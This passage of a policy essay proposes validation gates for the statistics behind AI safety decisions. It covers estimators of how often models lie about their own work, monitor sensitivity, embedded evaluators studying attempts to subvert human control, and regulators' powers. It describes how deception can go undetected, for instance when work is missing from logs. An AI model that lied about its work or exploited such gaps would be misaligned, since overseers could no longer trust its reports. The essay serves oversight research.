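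Both methods rely on the same human readers, so their estimates can agree and still both be too low. The trial period is also the first chance to compare the estimates with real use. If a model's estimated rate is 0.5% in simulated conversations and 1.2% in real ones, the real-use rate is 2.4 times the simulated one, which is within the threefold allowance from step 2. If it were four times as high, the company would have to lower its limit, even though the estimator had measured the simulated conversations correctly.

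The example ends in step 8 with an approval that covers only work reports in ordinary chat where the log records everything the model did. The approval doesn't cover agents that work unsupervised for days, or false statements about anything other than the model's own work. EMA and FDA put similar limits on the statistical methods they accept for drug trials.

In its draft, FDA also asks for a plan to keep a model credible after its first use, including how often to check its performance and what would trigger a retest. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise link the evidence for an AI agent to conditions for revalidating it. In the example, the approval ends after a year, or sooner if the company changes the judge, the real rate turns out to be more than three times the estimate, or someone discovers a kind of lie that the readers can't recognise.

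Another possible trigger is a sharp fall in the share of lies the judge catches, which the company can estimate each time it uses the method. The three missed lies among 2,700 reports suggest about 22 among all the unflagged ones, so the judge caught roughly 80 of 102 lies, or 78%. But because that estimate rests on only three missed lies, the true share could be from about 56% to 95%. A trigger set at 70% would often go off by chance, so the company might combine data from several releases before acting.

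The approval expires on a fixed date because some changes may not set off any trigger. Suppose a later model does part of its work in a way the log doesn't record. The readers would find fewer lies because they could no longer check the model's claims about that work, and the estimated rate would fall. The triggers might not go off, since the same incomplete logs would also hide lies in real use. When the approval expires, someone has to ask again whether the log is complete.

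## Who would run such a gate, and what would it cost?

The person running such a gate could work for the developer, an outside evaluator or a government agency. In drug trials, much of this job falls to the regulator. FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so sponsors have to answer its statisticians' questions. It also reviews drugs from competing companies, which lets it see the same method used well and badly. Its reviewers were able to repeat the MCP-Mod simulations and find the mistakes in BOIN because applicants had to show their work to get the agency's designation. No AI organisation appears to combine this power, expertise and access.

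### What public bodies can do

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having the power to run such a gate. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents, test a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission has to find grounds to intervene, whereas a drug company has to show FDA that its drug works.

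Britain's AISI has the technical skill to run such a gate. It published the HiBayES package for small evaluations and built the cyber range that OpenAI's models broke into. But it is a research organisation that depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to stop a release.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently a new name for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That would be a bad arrangement for a gate, because a political office may want a model released or held back for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

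In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outside statisticians could not check the testing rules for errors.

### Reviews inside a developer

A developer's own staff have the most access, and its leaders can stop a release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and external release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or call off the release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the document in detail.

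The evidence changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model and monitoring it. Before employees can use the model outside isolation, staff test its alignment and how easily they could monitor it. They test for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replay records of employees' coding sessions to measure how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during internal use.

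日本時事新聞 mentions no separate check on the statistics. The replayed coding sessions, for example, could give an estimated rate of misbehaviour. A reviewer at a validation gate would ask how often the interval around that estimate would contain the true rate, and whether coding sessions resemble the other work the model will do.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies write. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was then still writing its framework for them.

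A validation report would fit naturally in a safety case. If the case cites an estimated deception rate of 0.5% to show that a model rarely deceives users, a reviewer can ask for evidence that the estimator detects deception when it occurs. A reviewer who doesn't ask could approve a well-organised argument that relies on a wrong estimate.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Everyone except the committee members works for the company that wants to release the model. A drug company's managers have a similar conflict of interest, but a regulator then reviews the evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting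 the framework.

### Outsiders who review the tests

Outside evaluators usually use their own tests. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which each team applies its own methods. METR's time horizon, for instance, gives OpenAI a second measure of a model's abilities, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own tests are sound.

METR has also reviewed OpenAI's methods directly. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. To find out whether a malicious user could raise it to the High capability level, OpenAI trained the model for dangerous work in biology and hacking. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about how this was done, and OpenAI adopted nine.

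One of METR's recommendations was to do more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which an older model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline, so a newer model's rating might depend on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

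This is the kind of mistake a validation gate should catch, but METR's review was much narrower than a gate. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR also asked what results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, why it chose them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results.

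In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The nonprofit research lab Transluce has the assignment most like a validation gate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, including tests for deception and manipulation. They will have access to transcripts, some unpublished tests and safety case documents.

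Two of the other projects could help estimate how much OpenAI's tests miss. Apollo Research (2026) says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control, whether evaluations can bring out such attempts, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. If METR found 50 cases and the monitors had flagged 30 of them, the monitors' sensitivity would be about 60% for the kinds of misbehaviour METR can find.

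OpenAI controls much of this work. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use, so if an evaluation worked on released models but failed on an internal one, only the board committee would receive that result. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz describe the access as more restrictive than the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz still thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors.

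Evaluators who depend on voluntary access also have to keep several companies willing to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That may be a reasonable concession for access, but whoever runs a gate would have to be able to report that one company's estimator is worse than another's. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

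### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside assessors. The law sets no accuracy standard for the assessments. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that used a textbook formula and reported a "95%" interval whose true coverage was 78% would probably qualify for the exception.

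New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither requirement sets a standard for the statistics in a framework.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much this helps depends on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, they will not check error rates or coverage unless the framework includes commitments on them.

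The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating methods, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Its code of practice also calls for validity and reproducibility. The Commission could reasonably interpret these provisions to include evidence about an estimator's error rates. One validation report might then serve several governments, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers the company's duties under both the California and EU laws.

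The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, before the January dates they set for control standards and board reviews.

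### Can validation keep up with new models?

One objection to a gate is that it would take too long. FDA took 21 months from the application in March 2020 to accept BOIN, while OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

FDA's paired meetings on complex trial designs move faster, but preparing for them also takes time. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Industry Share Early Lessons From Complex Innovative Trial Designs Program*, industry representatives call the timelines tight and advise sponsors to have a "fully baked" design before the first meeting. FDA wants more simulation data earlier.

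The gate tests a method, and one method can serve many models, just as researchers can use BOIN for many drugs. The objection would be decisive if every new model needed a new gate. In the deception example, the revised estimate stays roughly correct even if the judge misses more of a new model's lies. Frequent releases also provide evidence about a method sooner. A developer that releases a model every two months can compare an old and a new estimator on four models in eight months, whereas four large drug trials would usually take years.

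Speed remains a problem when a test becomes too easy, as METR's tasks and AISI's hardest cyber range have for the newest models. Someone then has to build harder tests, and validating the estimator more quickly would not remove that delay. Until those tests exist, a developer should treat the ability as unmeasured and not presume that a model is below a dangerous level.

### How much work would it take?

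Drug companies find it hard to put a price on this kind of work. Devenport and colleagues note that methodology groups employ many senior, expensive experts, whose research time often isn't recorded as work on a particular drug. A group may lose knowledge it can't replace when one specialist leaves. A company can hire consultants instead, but it still needs someone on staff who can judge whether their proposal is suitable. An AI developer that hired an auditor would have the same need.

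For a rough sense of scale in the invented deception example, suppose a person takes five minutes to check each work report against the log.

| Task | Reports to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the readers on 300 lies and 300 honest reports | 600 | 50 |
| Using the new method alongside the old one for four releases | 11,920 | 993 |
| Simulation, second program, training the deceptive models (assumed) | none | 500 |

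The total is about 1,540 hours, or a little under a year of one person's work. Releases would not have to wait for the trial period to end, because the company would still use the old method to decide on them. If the company wanted the estimate only for choosing which models to audit more closely, it could skip the trial period and save almost two-thirds of the hours. This saving is the main argument for requiring less evidence when the stakes are lower, as FDA does in its draft on AI models. The company would be tempted never to do the skipped work, but it would have to do it before anyone used the estimate for a release.

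A large developer could easily afford this for a few important statistics. It would be harder for a small developer, or for a company that wanted to put hundreds of benchmarks through the gate.

### When a pass makes people careless

A gate could also do harm by making people trust a statistic too much. Suppose a company's old test stops 80% of dangerous models, and experts who review the rest stop half of them, so 10% get through. The company then adopts a validated test that stops 85%. If the experts trust it and review the rest less carefully, stopping only 10% of them, 13.5% of dangerous models will get through even though the test has improved.

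Approving a method for a narrow context of use helps only if the people making the decision read the limits. A stronger precaution is to keep measuring the experts' performance, for instance by occasionally giving them a model with a planted fault. Even without a gate, people can put too much trust in an unvalidated number because it has a neat confidence interval.

### Choosing the method that passes

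Developers might also look for the validated method that gives the result they want. Suppose five methods have passed validation, and each clears a model at the danger limit 2.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, a developer who tried all five would have about a 12% chance of getting the model cleared by at least one. The chance would be lower if the methods used the same data, but still above 2.5%.

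The remedy, as in drug trials, is to name the method in advance and report the result whatever it is. Someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the plan, or nobody can tell whether the company changed it. METR suggests that a developer could share its current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

An AI developer that hires its own auditor can also replace one that asks awkward questions, whereas a drug company can't replace the FDA with a more lenient regulator. OpenAI supports two California bills that could limit this switching: SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. A rule requiring developers to explain publicly why they changed auditors would help.

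### Rules that preserve poor methods

Devenport and colleagues quote Berry's (2025) warning that the "right way" of doing things "becomes frozen in lore", even when it isn't the best way. A formal gate could make this worse, because if only one estimator had passed, staff would have a good excuse to keep using it after someone invented a better one.

But methods also become entrenched without a gate. Drug companies kept using the incidence proportion for side effects even though no regulator's approval procedure made them. A gate might even help new methods by providing a recognised way to replace old ones. For that to work, passing should permit a method's use without requiring it, as with MCP-Mod, and old methods should have to meet the same standard when their approval expires.

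### Could competitors validate methods together?

Sharing the work would lower its cost and make it harder for a developer to invent a convenient method of its own. In the US, however, agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

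Drug companies compete too, but Devenport and colleagues argue that they can collaborate on methods if they regard the medicine itself as the valuable secret. The companies in the SAVVY project, for example, shared only summary results. AI developers could test an estimator for deception in a similar way. An independent group would write the program and supply the planted lies, and each company would report only the share its judge caught. The planted lies would have to stay out of the companies' training data, or the next round would overstate how well the judges work.

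Jointly testing whether an estimator is accurate would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing on when to release models, because competitors could still make their own decisions with the estimator. If they also agreed to withhold every model with an estimated deception rate above 1%, they would be jointly restricting what they sell, which is much closer to what the subscribers allege. A government could set such a limit by law without any agreement between the companies.
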